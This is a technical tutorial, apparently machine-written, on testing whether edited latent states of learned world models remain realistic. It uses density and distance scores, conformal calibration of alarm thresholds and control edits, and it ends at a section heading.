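# Checking whether an edited world-model state is realistic: density, uncertainty and decoder tests

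## World-model states, edits and what in-distribution means

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment, such as a video game or a robot's workspace, will change in response to an agent's actions. If the model is good enough, the agent can practise or plan inside it instead of acting in the real environment. Many world models compress what the agent has observed into a latent state, a vector or set of codes that stores the model's current estimate of the environment, and predict from that state instead of directly from images.

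Researchers can't tell what a latent state means by looking at its numbers, so they edit the numbers, put the edited state back into the model, and observe what the agent does or what the model predicts next. If a simulated car brakes when they change the numbers that seem to encode its distance to a wall, those numbers probably influence the braking.

This inference can fail because a network computes an output for any input vector, including vectors that no observation would produce, and its behaviour on those may have little to do with how it normally works. An edited state should therefore be "in-distribution", which roughly means that the model could plausibly have been in it. The term covers at least four properties, and a state can have some of them without the others.

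### The parts of a world model

The encoder turns an observation, usually an image, into a latent state. The dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. The decoder turns a latent state back into an image. A policy, which is strictly part of the agent and not the world model, chooses the actions. Running the dynamics model on its own outputs produces a rollout, an imagined sequence of states. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes a rollout from a "trajectory", a sequence of interactions with the real environment.

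One widely used design is the recurrent state-space model, or RSSM, which the Dreamer family of agents uses. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its latent state has two parts: a deterministic memory h, and a random code z that consists of discrete choices, each sampled from its own small probability distribution. With a for the action and x for the observation, each step runs like this:

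- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). The old memory, old code and last action fix the new memory completely.
- zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). The encoder samples a code using the memory and the current observation.
- ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ). The dynamics predictor samples a code from the memory alone.

A state with the encoder's code is a posterior state, and a state with the predictor's code is a prior state. *DreamTest* (2026) explains that the model learns both kinds of code during training but has only the prior available during imagination. Training pulls the two distributions together, mostly by moving the predictor towards the encoder. A weaker term, with a tenth of the weight, also makes the encoder's codes easier to predict.

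DreamerV3's decoder and policy each take both h and z as input. The policy never receives the image itself, so a researcher who edits h and z controls its entire input, which is a large part of why editing is attractive.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses an existing image network, DINOv2, as its encoder and leaves it frozen, so the latent state is a set of feature vectors, one for each patch of the image. A transformer predicts the next frame's features from a short history of past features and actions. There is no learned policy; a planner searches for action sequences whose predicted final features are close to those of a goal image. Zhou and colleagues train an optional decoder separately, for visualisation, and planning does not depend on its pictures.

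### What researchers change, and why

Researchers usually edit a latent state after training a probe, a small separate model that predicts some quantity, such as the position of a ball, from that state. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, which the edit is meant to test. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes earlier work that used this method on game-playing agents. In one case, researchers decoded a recurrent network's actions in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, roughly 50 steps ahead, then changed the hidden state to show that the decoded plan steered the later moves.

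The simplest edit adds a direction to a hidden activation. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) tests this on IRIS, a world model that predicts Atari frames as sequences of discrete tokens. Zhang took the weights of a linear probe for ball or paddle position as a direction w, and replaced a hidden activation h with h + αw. (Here h is an activation inside a transformer, not Dreamer's memory.) The predictions changed more as α increased, with correlations of at least 0.96, and at α = 40 the paddle direction had about 16 times the effect of the ball directions. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The results are some evidence for this, but a large enough push in a random direction would probably disturb the predictions too, and the results don't show that h + 40w resembles an activation the model produces on its own.

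Swapping coordinates is a slightly more careful method. The researcher keeps most of the latent state and copies a few entries from another natural state, such as one where the ball is on the opposite side. More elaborate versions first transform the latent space so that the variable of interest has its own entries.

Patching from another run replaces a whole component or the entire state. The most favourable version is a reference patch, which takes the replacement from a real observation of the situation the researcher wants the model to be in. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this patch with ten editing methods that have to infer the correction without that observation. The reference patch improved predictions over the eight steps after the edit in all nine combinations of three world models and three tasks, and it beat the best of the ten methods in eight of them.

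Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, give a good example of a successful edit. Their world model tracks two colliding objects in a simulated arena, with a latent state of 192 numbers. They wanted to change one object's velocity once and have the model continue on its own for 12 steps as though the object had really been moving that way. They first confirmed that the model could predict the altered future when it received the new velocity as an observation through its ordinary update. Then they fitted an edit confined to four directions in the latent state. This edit met their preset criteria in two of three freshly trained models, while random edits of the same size met them in none. Edits to position failed the controls, so a better-looking rollout after one of them was not evidence of a targeted change.

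### Four meanings of in-distribution

Liu and Chen could compute the state their model would have reached by observing the altered situation. Researchers often have no such state for comparison and have to judge the edited state by its resemblance to natural ones, so the kind of resemblance they use matters a lot.

The loosest reading is that the state is common overall, meaning that it lies in a region where natural latent states are dense. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the codes in DreamerV2, the previous version of Dreamer, have so many possible values that they rarely repeat, and it compares states by their deterministic part instead. A usable test therefore can't just check whether a state has occurred before. It has to measure nearness or density, or at least compare the size of an edit with the natural spread. *How do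 LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of language models, compares the shift that each edit causes with the differences among natural activations from 3,000 trials.

Then there is the question of whether the parts of the state occur together. Take an RSSM and replace z with a code from a different episode. The new code is legal and h is untouched, but h may summarise a walk down a corridor while z encodes a staircase. Yao and colleagues' edits to DreamerV3 have this structure. They change the probabilities from which the model samples z, and they keep the existing h. Even their reference patch is a hybrid, since it puts a code from a real observation beside a memory that has already been through four steps of the model's own predictions. Nor does the edit stay in z, because the model computes its next memory from both parts. When Yao and colleagues reset a later z to its unedited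 value, most of the edit's effect survived. When they reset h, the effect disappeared. (DINO-WM has no separate memory, but an edited frame beside unedited earlier frames raises the same problem.)

A state can pass both of those tests and still be one that could not follow from the preceding history. For example, a researcher might copy h and z together from another episode. The copied state is natural and its parts fit together, but if the agent was at the other end of the maze one step earlier, no single action could have brought it here. In an RSSM, the previous state and action determine h exactly, so any change to h is inconsistent with the history. The code z is random, so its fit with the history depends on its probability under the predictor. That probability is never zero, because Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into each discrete choice to keep training stable.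 Every code is therefore possible, and only its degree of improbability is informative.

An edited state that breaks with the preceding trajectory is sometimes acceptable. Liu and Chen's edits make an object's velocity jump for no physical reason, but they trained their main models on trajectories that contain such jumps. When they changed both velocity components at once, models trained on more kinds of jumps predicted better. The median error at the end of the rollout was 0.179 for models trained without jumps, 0.130 for models trained on jumps in one component, and 0.050 for models trained on both kinds.

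Finally, people sometimes call a state "in-distribution" when they hope the model predicts correctly from it, which is a matter of accuracy rather than familiarity. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) define this accuracy precisely. One of their requirements for a faithful world model is that predicting forward from an encoded state gives the same latent state as letting the real environment take its step and encoding the result. They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three deliberately simple control tasks, and none of the models was faithful. For TD-MPC2 trained on images of a pendulum or a cart-pole, the agreement between predicted and encoded states was close to zero. When they removed the agent's other trained parts and planned with the latent dynamics alone, its reward dropped sharply. The test episodes were all real, though they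 came from a random policy, so some of the situations may have been unusual for these agents.

So predictions from a natural state can still be inaccurate. RSSM rollouts from unusual states can also drift into familiar regions while their mismatch with the true environment remains large, as Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams*.

### Why edits tend to leave the distribution

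Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that mixing pieces of natural states generally does not produce another natural state. The simplest example needs only two coordinates. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge, so both are natural. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives the patched point (r, r). Its distance from the origin is √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 1.41r, so it lies outside the disc even though each of its coordinates came from a natural state.

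Not every swap leaves the natural region. Starting from (r/2, 0) and (0, r/2), the patched point is about 0.71r from the centre, well inside the region. But there is always some pair whose patched point falls outside, unless the region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. In such a box, every swap stays inside because the range of each coordinate doesn't depend on the others.

Training an RSSM makes the code z predictable from the memory h, so its common states are far from forming a box, in which any memory could go with any code. Swapping z alone should therefore produce unusual pairs quite often, unless the researcher chooses the donor state carefully.

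Adding a direction has a more obvious problem, since a large enough α takes the state out of any bounded region. Grant and colleagues point to published experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. They also tested three popular editing methods on trained networks. For all three, the edited states were farther from the natural states than two samples of natural states were from each other, as measured by the earth mover's distance (the least work it takes to move one cloud of points onto another). Findings that rest on those methods may still hold, because some departures are harmless, although others switch on computation that natural states never trigger.

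### An invented example

In this invented example, a latent state consists of a position p and a velocity v. Across natural states, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so an object far to the right is nearly always moving right. The decoder draws only the position. The model starts in the natural state p = 1, v = 1, and a researcher tries three edits.

| State | (p, v) | What the researcher did |
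|---|---|---|
| Natural | (1, 1) | Nothing |
| Edit A | (2, 2) | Added the direction (1, 1), along which p and v tend to rise together |
| Edit B | (1, −1) | Kept the position and took the velocity of another state, such as (−1, −1) |
| Edit C | (4, 3.6) | Moved the position very far, and set the velocity to its average value for that position, 0.9 × 4 |

Edit B combines two values that are each ordinary but rarely occur together in natural states. The decoder ignores velocity, so edit B produces the same image as the unedited state, which is one reason to be wary of a convincing image. In edit C, position and velocity fit each other, but natural states rarely have values that extreme. Edit A is somewhere between the natural state and edit C. The example has no history or dynamics model, so it cannot show whether a state follows from the past or whether predictions from it would come true.

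### Two statistics for judging a check

Most checks on an edited state produce a number, which is useful only if it correlates with something the researcher cares about. When each case is either positive or negative (the edit wrecked the model's predictions, or it did not), the usual statistic is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two bad edits score 5 and 3, and three good ones score 4, 2 and 1. The bad edit scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a bad edit and a good one, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so even when it is high, the researcher still has to choose the score at which to flag an edit.

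When the outcome varies in degree, such as the size of the prediction error, researchers often use Spearman's rank correlation. They replace each value with its rank and compute the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. The result is 1 if both lists have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In *Compact but Moving*, a follow-up to the collision study, Chen and Liu (2026) use it to compare the predicted and measured effects of 52 small changes to a latent state. They state that this tests the order of the effects, not their sizes.

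For a single TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 control tasks, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found a rank correlation of −0.11 between the reward on each task and the agreement between predicted and encoded states. The agent's performance on a task was therefore almost no guide to how accurately its world model predicted.

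## Choosing the comparison states and the alarm threshold

A researcher has to choose the reference set (the natural latent states that count as normal) and decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. It is best to make both choices before seeing the edit's score, because almost any edit looks fine against some reference set.

### Which natural states to compare with

Suppose one number in a racing game's latent state tracks the car's speed. A researcher takes a state from a hairpin bend and sets that number to 45. The table compares this edit with four invented reference sets.

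| Reference set | Mean | Standard deviation | Distance of 45 from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posterior states | 50 | 20 | 0.25 standard deviations |
| Posterior states from the first 20 steps of a race | 25 | 10 | 2 standard deviations |
| Posterior states from hairpin bends | 20 | 5 | 5 standard deviations |
| Prior states from hairpin bends, ten steps into a rollout | 30 | 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |

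The edit is unremarkable compared with all states, but cars in hairpins almost never go that fast. If the researcher wants to know how the policy handles an ordinary hairpin, the hairpin states are the right comparison. Under Grant and colleagues' definition, an edit meant to produce a state of class K is divergent if it falls outside the natural states of class K, even if it resembles states of another class. K is the class the researcher intends, not the one the state started in, so an edit that moves a ball from left to right needs to be compared with states where the ball is on the right.

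In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026; not the Liu and Chen of the collision study) match language-model runs on the outcome in a similar way. They record each neuron's normal range separately for natural runs that lead to each of two answers.

The policy that collected the comparison states also matters. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested three TD-MPC2 models with a readout of one task variable. The readout passed the test when the starting states came from the trained policy but failed when they came from random actions. A reference set from one policy may therefore be a poor guide to edits made under another, and the same may be true across tasks if one model serves several.

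Whether to use posterior or prior states depends mostly on when the edit is made. If the model has just received an image, posterior states are the natural comparison. If the edit comes ten steps into a rollout, prior states at the same depth are the fair comparison, since even an unedited state has probably drifted by then. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) has a convenient scale for this drift, which is the distance between the rollout's state and the posterior state of the true situation at the same moment, divided by the average distance between posterior states of unrelated situations. At a value of 1, the rollout's state is as far from the right state as an unrelated one would be on average.

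But prior states reflect the model's own errors. Berger and colleagues compared predicted rewards with the rewards that the same actions earned in the environment. The predictions were accurate when the model kept receiving observations, but rollouts without observations systematically overestimated the reward. An edit that makes a situation look better than it is could therefore seem realistic when compared with states from such rollouts. When an edit passes against prior states but fails against posterior ones, the researcher should report both results.

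The version of the state that the researcher stores also matters. Vakalis tested whether a task variable could be read from six versions of DreamerV3's state at four points in training. Only the posterior logits, the raw scores that determine the probability of each code, passed the test at all four. The sampled code, the memory h and the two joined together passed at none, and even 1,024 samples did not match the logits. A reference set of sampled codes may lack information that the model had. Researchers who edit logits, as Yao and colleagues do, need natural logits for comparison anyway.

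Matching shrinks the reference set quickly. A researcher who matches on hairpins, a single track, step 200 and a rival car ahead may have a dozen states left. I would match first on the variable being edited and any others involved in the claim, and match more loosely on the rest.

### Splitting by episode

Consecutive frames of an episode are nearly identical, so a thousand of them contain far less information than a thousand frames from separate episodes. They can also make the alarm threshold too low. If a researcher shuffles all the frames and fits a score on half of them, almost every remaining frame closely matches one in the fitting half and gets an unrealistically low score. A threshold based on those scores would raise too many alarms on new episodes.

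The remedy is to assign whole episodes to separate groups for fitting the score, setting the threshold and running the final test. The episodes used to set the threshold should also be absent from the world model's training data, because the model may fit that data better than new data.

Sometimes the data need to be split by a unit larger than the episode. CoinRun is a platform game with generated levels, and two episodes on the same level share its terrain. Yao and colleagues therefore split their CoinRun data by level, using eight levels to fit their editors, eight to choose settings and 47 for the test. They averaged the results within each level before averaging across levels, so that every level counted equally regardless of how many edits it had. Vakalis similarly treats each family of related test runs as the independent unit, fixing readouts and thresholds on 48 families and evaluating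 on 96 others.

### Setting the threshold

A rule such as "flag anything beyond three standard deviations" has a known false-alarm rate only if the scores follow a known distribution. Split conformal calibration avoids that assumption. It requires only that the calibration states and any new natural state be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The steps are:

1. Fit the score on one group of episodes and freeze it.
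2. Score n natural states from other episodes, one state per episode.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate a, and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, as the threshold, and flag an edited state whose score is higher.

With n = 199 and a = 0.05, the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190, so the threshold is the 190th calibration score. If one new natural state is added to the 199 and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 200 positions. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/200, or 5%.

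The same calculation can produce a p-value instead of a yes-or-no answer. The researcher counts the calibration scores at least as high as the edit's, adds 1, and divides by n + 1. If four of the 199 are that high, p = 5/200 = 0.025. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that adding 1 keeps the guarantee exact for a finite sample and prevents a p-value of zero.

The size of the reference set limits how low a false-alarm rate a researcher can guarantee. With 19 scores and a = 0.05, the threshold is the highest score. With 18, the formula gives rank 19, which does not exist, so no threshold can guarantee that rate. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 episodes.

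The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over the calibration sets the researcher might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates how a set with unusually low scores makes every later state look more suspicious. For continuous scores, the actual false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points when each set has 199 states, and nearly 5 points when it has 19.

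Drawing one state per episode discards most of the data, and *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) warns that the result may be highly variable. Researchers can repeat the draw many times and average the p-values, but this weakens the guarantee. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) proves that the error rate of this version is at most twice the nominal rate, so a nominal 5% could be 10%.

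The calibration states must also be clean. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) starts from the case where they are not. Suppose ten of the 199 states come from black screens between levels and have the ten highest scores. The 190th score is then the lowest of those ten and higher than the score of any genuine state, so a badly broken edit could pass.

A researcher who tests 100 edits at a = 0.05 should expect about five alarms even if all 100 states are natural. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged cases. P-values that share a calibration set are not independent, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that this makes some ways of combining them invalid, such as Fisher's test. According to *Beyond Validity* (2026), Benjamini–Hochberg can handle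 this kind of dependence.

The guarantee limits false alarms on natural states, but it doesn't limit the number of bad edits that go unnoticed. It holds for any score, even a useless one. If the score were a random number, the procedure would still flag 5% of natural states, but it would miss 95% of bad edits, however severe. A score below the threshold therefore means that the state wasn't unusual by this measure. It doesn't show that the state is natural, especially if the researcher adjusted the edit until the alarm stopped.

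### A calibrated threshold in a robot safety filter

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, calibrated a threshold of this kind for a safety filter, which overrides a robot's action when a world model predicts that the action will lead to failure. The filter can miss a failure if the model's prediction is wrong. In one of their examples, a simulated car drives into a hazard that was missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place. Seo and colleagues therefore also treat a predicted step as a failure when its uncertainty, measured by the disagreement among several networks that predict the next latent state, exceeds the threshold. They applied this test to the model's own predictions, but the calibration would work the same way for edits.

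They reduce each calibration trajectory to one number because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other. For two of their three tasks, this number is the 95th percentile of the trajectory's uncertainties, so 5% of the steps may lie above it. They then apply the conformal rank to these numbers.

| Task | Calibration trajectories | Steps allowed above the threshold | Trajectories allowed to break that limit | Rank of the threshold |
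|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 500 | 5% | 5% | 476th |
| Simulated arm removing a block from a stack | 100 | 5% | 5% | 96th |
| Real arm playing Jenga | 30 | 10% | 10% | 28th |

For the car, at least 95% of new trajectories from the same source should have at least 95% of their steps below the threshold. This is looser than a 5% limit on each step. A randomly chosen natural step could raise an alarm up to 9.75% of the time, because every step could raise one in the 5% of trajectories that break the limit, and so could 5% of the steps in the other 95%. Using each trajectory's maximum would have given a stricter guarantee, but Seo and colleagues found that noise in the uncertainty estimates then pushed the threshold so high that it missed many unfamiliar steps.

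They tested the car with 1,000 training trajectories that never entered the unsafe region. They knew the car's true dynamics, so they could compute which states were actually safe. With the calibrated threshold, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the figure for unsafe states to 43%. Lowering it by 0.3 increased that figure to 96% but reduced the figure for safe states to 85%.

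The same experiment shows that calibration does little for a weak score. Seo and colleagues calibrated several other scores on the same held-out data. One was a density model given only the latent state, and the resulting filter recognised 56% of unsafe states. When the density model was also given the action, the filter recognised 87%.

In the block task, the robot failed in 41% of 1,000 trials without a filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and 20% with the calibrated filter. But the calibrated filter also left more attempts unfinished, 8% instead of 1%. With a filter based on a cruder measure of disagreement, the robot failed slightly less often, at 18%, but left 28% of attempts unfinished.

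Even if few steps in natural data exceed the threshold, most alarms can be false when unfamiliar steps are rarer still. Suppose 1% of steps are unfamiliar, and the alarm catches all of them but also flags 5% of the others. Only about one alarm in six would then be correct. Seo and colleagues rely on the rarity of steps above the threshold when they write that such steps can be "reliably classified as OOD" (out-of-distribution), but rarity alone doesn't establish this. Researchers who edit states face less of this problem because they know which states they changed, but an alarm alone is still weak evidence that the edit went wrong.

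### Control edits

A researcher should put several control states through the same code and scores as the edit.

The first is the untouched state, written back into the model. With the same actions and random numbers, the model should reproduce its original rollout exactly, as Yao and colleagues verified for their model. If it doesn't, the editing code has a bug. The control also gives the state's score before the edit. If that score was already above the threshold, the alarm can't be attributed to the edit.

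When a trained network produces the edits, the researcher can also test it with a request for no change. Yao and colleagues did this with a small trained editor for DreamerV3 on Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart. Over the eight steps after the edit, the editor improved the overlap between the predicted and real cart and pole by 3.22 percentage points, whether the request was to change the image or to leave it as it was. The improvement apparently came from a general correction, so it would be poor evidence that the model uses the variable named in the request.

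A natural state from another episode, with h and z copied together, shows how the scores respond to a realistic state that doesn't fit the current episode. It should usually pass checks on the state alone, but checks on its fit with the history should flag it. It also shows how much the agent's behaviour changes whenever the situation changes. If an unrelated natural state changes the steering as much as the edit does, the effect is not specific to the edited variable.

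Another comparison is a random edit of equal size, which tests whether the direction of the change matters. In the Cartpole experiment, random edits of the same length as the trained editor's improved the overlap by only 0.24 points. However, matching only the length can make the test too easy to pass. In a latent state with hundreds of entries, natural states may hardly vary in most random directions, so a random edit can look stranger than the real one for that reason alone. A stricter control takes the difference between two random natural states and rescales it to the edit's length. For discrete codes, the researcher can replace the same number of entries with other legal values.

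### Making a reference patch

The most informative control is the reference patch, because it shows what the model's state would look like if the intended situation had occurred. The researcher saves the model's state and random numbers at the chosen step, obtains a real observation of the intended situation, and encodes it. The researcher then replaces the original state with the encoded one and runs the model forward with the same actions and random numbers as in the edited run. If the patch has the expected effect and the edit doesn't, the problem is in the edit. If neither does, the model may not use the variable, or the researcher may have patched the wrong part of the state.

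In an RSSM, the researcher also has to decide whether to keep or replace the memory h. Keeping it, as Yao and colleagues do, makes the patched state a hybrid of old and new parts. To get a matching memory, the researcher has to feed the model a sequence of observations that leads to the intended situation. Variables such as velocity often require a sequence anyway, because a single image may not show them.

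The observation must also come from the right moment. When Yao and colleagues used one from eight steps too early in Crafter, a survival game, the patch's immediate effect went from an improvement of 2.71 points to a loss of 0.48. The average size of the change was almost the same (73.64 and 73.47), so they could not have detected the mistake from size alone.

A simulator can supply the observation if the researcher can save and restore its full state, change the variable of interest, and render the result. Setting variables directly is quick but can create impossible scenes, such as two overlapping objects. Vakalis instead starts from a real state and executes different actions in the environment, so every situation is reachable. Before judging the model's predictions, Vakalis checks whether the readout can detect the effect of those actions in the real outcomes. The readout could not do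 this for the three TD-MPC2 models, so Vakalis drew no conclusion about their predictions.

Often the intended situation can't be staged, because the data are old recordings, a real robot would break, or the game can't restore a saved state. A researcher can then search the recordings for the closest natural cases and report how close they are. The researcher can also test the editing method on a similar situation that can be staged. If an edit that moves a block by 5 centimetres agrees with its reference patch, a 7-centimetre edit is more believable, but a 50-centimetre edit is not. The researcher could also alter the image and encode it, but a crudely altered image may be unlike the images the encoder was trained on.

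If the situation cannot occur in the environment, there is no natural state to compare it with, and the experiment shows only how the network responds to an unnatural input.

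## Scoring the state by distance and density

Calibration sets a score's false-alarm rate, but the choice of score determines which bad edits are detected. The simplest scores measure how far an edited state is from the reference set, or how dense the natural states are around it. They require only natural states, not examples of bad edits.

### Mahalanobis distance

Plain distance from the mean weights all directions equally. In the invented example with position p and velocity v, edit B at (1, −1) is about 1.41 from the mean, as far as the unedited state (1, 1). Edit A at (2, 2) is twice as far. So B looks like the better edit, even though natural states rarely combine those two values.

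Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in units of its natural spread. Because p and v have a correlation of 0.9, it helps to replace them with two quantities that are uncorrelated:

- s = (p + v)/√2 is large when both values are high. Its variance is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.
- t = (p − v)/√2 is large when they disagree. Its variance is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

The squared distance is the sum of the squares, each divided by its variance, d² = s²/1.9 + t²/0.1. A small disagreement between position and velocity (t) therefore adds as much to d² as a large change in both together (s).

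The general formula is d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where x is the state, μ is the mean of the reference set, and Σ is its covariance matrix, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ combines the change of directions and the division in one step. For the example, this gives d² = (p² − 1.8pv + v²)/0.19.

| State | (p, v) | Plain distance | s²/1.9 | t²/0.1 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
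| Natural | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Edit A | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 4.21 | 0 | 4.21 |
| Edit B | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Edit C | (4, 3.6) | 5.38 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 16 |

If the natural states follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution, 99% of them have a d² below 9.21. B and C exceed that limit, but A is within it, and about 12% of natural states would be farther out than A. Real latent states are often far from Gaussian, so a conformal threshold is safer than this theoretical one.

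The same total can also be split as d² = p² + (v − 0.9p)²/0.19, where p² measures how unusual the position is and the second term measures how unusual the velocity is for that position. Edit C scores 16 + 0 and edit B scores 1 + 19. In this split, C's high score comes from its position and B's comes mostly from its velocity. When an edit changes only some entries of a latent state, the second term is worth computing separately because it compares the changed entries with what the unchanged ones predict.

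### Estimating the distance in a thousand dimensions

A latent state with 1,024 entries has a covariance matrix with 524,800 distinct values (1,024 × 1,025 / 2). If the reference set has 1,024 states or fewer, the estimated matrix has zero variance in some directions, so it can't be inverted.

Even a larger reference set can mislead. Suppose a researcher fits the mean and covariance to 2,048 independent Gaussian states. The fitted states have an average d² of about 1,024, but new states from the same distribution average about 2,050. Every new state would exceed a threshold taken from the fitting data. With 10,240 fitted states, the average for new ones falls to about 1,140. This is another reason to set the threshold on separate episodes.

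The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler matrix. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, use a common form that replaces Σ with Σ + λI, adding a constant λ to every variance. This stabilises the inverse but makes the score less sensitive in the narrow directions where mismatched parts show up. With λ = 0.1, the score of edit B falls from 20 to 10, while that of edit C falls only from 16 to 14.8. The researcher should choose λ without looking at the edits and recalibrate the threshold afterwards.

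Some researchers instead use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores any direction with no variance in the reference set. Outside reinforcement learning, *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026) applies this method to a network that predicts how a reactor accident will develop. The covariance is easy to estimate in that case because there are ten continuous variables and 2.87 million training states. The pseudo-inverse is riskier for edited latent states, because an edit along an ignored direction adds nothing to the score, however large it is. Such an edit should be flagged, since no natural state varies in that direction.

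Principal component analysis (PCA) can avoid this problem. It finds the directions along which the reference set varies most, and the researcher keeps perhaps the first 50. The researcher then computes two scores for the state. The first is the Mahalanobis distance within those directions, and the second is the residual, which is the squared length of the part of the state outside them.

Both scores are necessary. Suppose a researcher keeps only the direction s in the invented example. Edit B then has a distance of 0 within that direction, but its squared residual is 2, compared with a natural average of 0.1. Edit C has an ordinary squared residual of 0.08, but its score within the kept direction is 15.2.

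### Separate means and nearest neighbours

A single mean is a poor summary when natural states form several clusters. A racing game might have one cluster for straights and another for hairpins, with very few states between them. The overall mean could lie in that gap, and scoring states by their distance from it would then give good scores to states that almost never occur.

Image classification researchers give each class its own mean but share one covariance matrix across classes. They score an image by its distance from the nearest class mean. For an edited state, the relevant mean is that of the situation the edit was meant to produce.

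Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why Mahalanobis distance works well for some image networks and badly for others in *Mahalanobis++*. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the method missed 58.2% of unfamiliar ones with a SwinV2 network, but only 31.3% with a vision transformer that classified slightly less accurately. In the SwinV2 network, feature vector lengths varied far more than they would under a Gaussian with a shared covariance. Short vectors got low distances whether or not the image was familiar, so black or single-colour images often went undetected.

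Their remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance. This improved detection consistently across 44 networks. However, multiplying the whole latent state by 3 leaves the normalised score unchanged, so a researcher who normalises should test an edited state's length separately.

Müller and Hein also describe relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance under one overall Gaussian from the distance under the class model. The subtraction cancels features that are equally unusual for every class. This helps tell similar classes apart, but it could hide an edit that is strange in every situation.

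Nearest-neighbour scores avoid assumptions about the shape of the reference set. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines one as the average plain distance from a predicted state to its k nearest states in a reference set. Suppose a model stores a robot's heading as a cosine and a sine, so that natural states lie on a circle of radius 1, and suppose they cover it densely and evenly. The centre of the circle is the mean, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 0, while that of every natural state is 2. But the centre is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, much farther than natural states are from theirs.

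Entries of the state vector with a large numerical range dominate plain distance, so the entries usually need rescaling first. The reference set should also exclude the episode that the researcher edited. If it contains the unedited state, the distance to the nearest neighbour cannot exceed the size of the edit, so any small edit will look natural.

It also matters which state the researcher scores. Yu and colleagues trained a DreamerV3 model on collision-free runs past an obstacle. These runs contained little variety in steering near the obstacle, and the model learned to respond too weakly to steering there. When they changed the steering, the real outcome changed, but the predicted next state stayed close to familiar ones. The average nearest-neighbour score for these cases never crossed a threshold that accepted 90% of natural cases, however much they changed the steering. Similarly,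 if the dynamics model largely ignores an edit to a state, scoring only the next state could make the edit look realistic.

### Suspiciously good scores

In 1,024 dimensions, a natural state's typical squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1,024, because each direction contributes 1 on average. For Gaussian states the standard deviation is √2,048, or about 45, so almost all natural states score between 890 and 1,160, far from 0.

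Averaged states score unusually low. The mean of the reference set scores exactly 0, the average of two unrelated natural states scores about 512, and the average of ten scores about 102. All of these would pass a test that flags only high scores. This matters because researchers often edit states by averaging, either replacing an activation with its average to erase a piece of information or moving a state to the mean of another class.

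Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, explain how the most probable point can be unrepresentative. A Gaussian's density is highest at its mean, but in many dimensions the region near the mean has very little volume. If every direction has variance 1, almost all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √d from the mean, where d is the number of dimensions. This shell is the Gaussian's typical set. In general, a distribution's typical set contains the points whose negative log-probability is close to its average value.

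The test therefore needs a lower threshold as well as an upper one. With conformal p-values, the researcher computes one p-value for unusually high scores and another for unusually low ones, then doubles the smaller. Flagging states whose doubled p-value is at or below 5% requires at least 39 calibration scores. In the two-dimensional example, the lower threshold would add little because natural states near the mean are common.

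A two-sided test is still easy to fool deliberately. A researcher could move an averaged state away from the mean until its distance is typical, and the state would pass even though it might not resemble any natural state.

### Categorical codes

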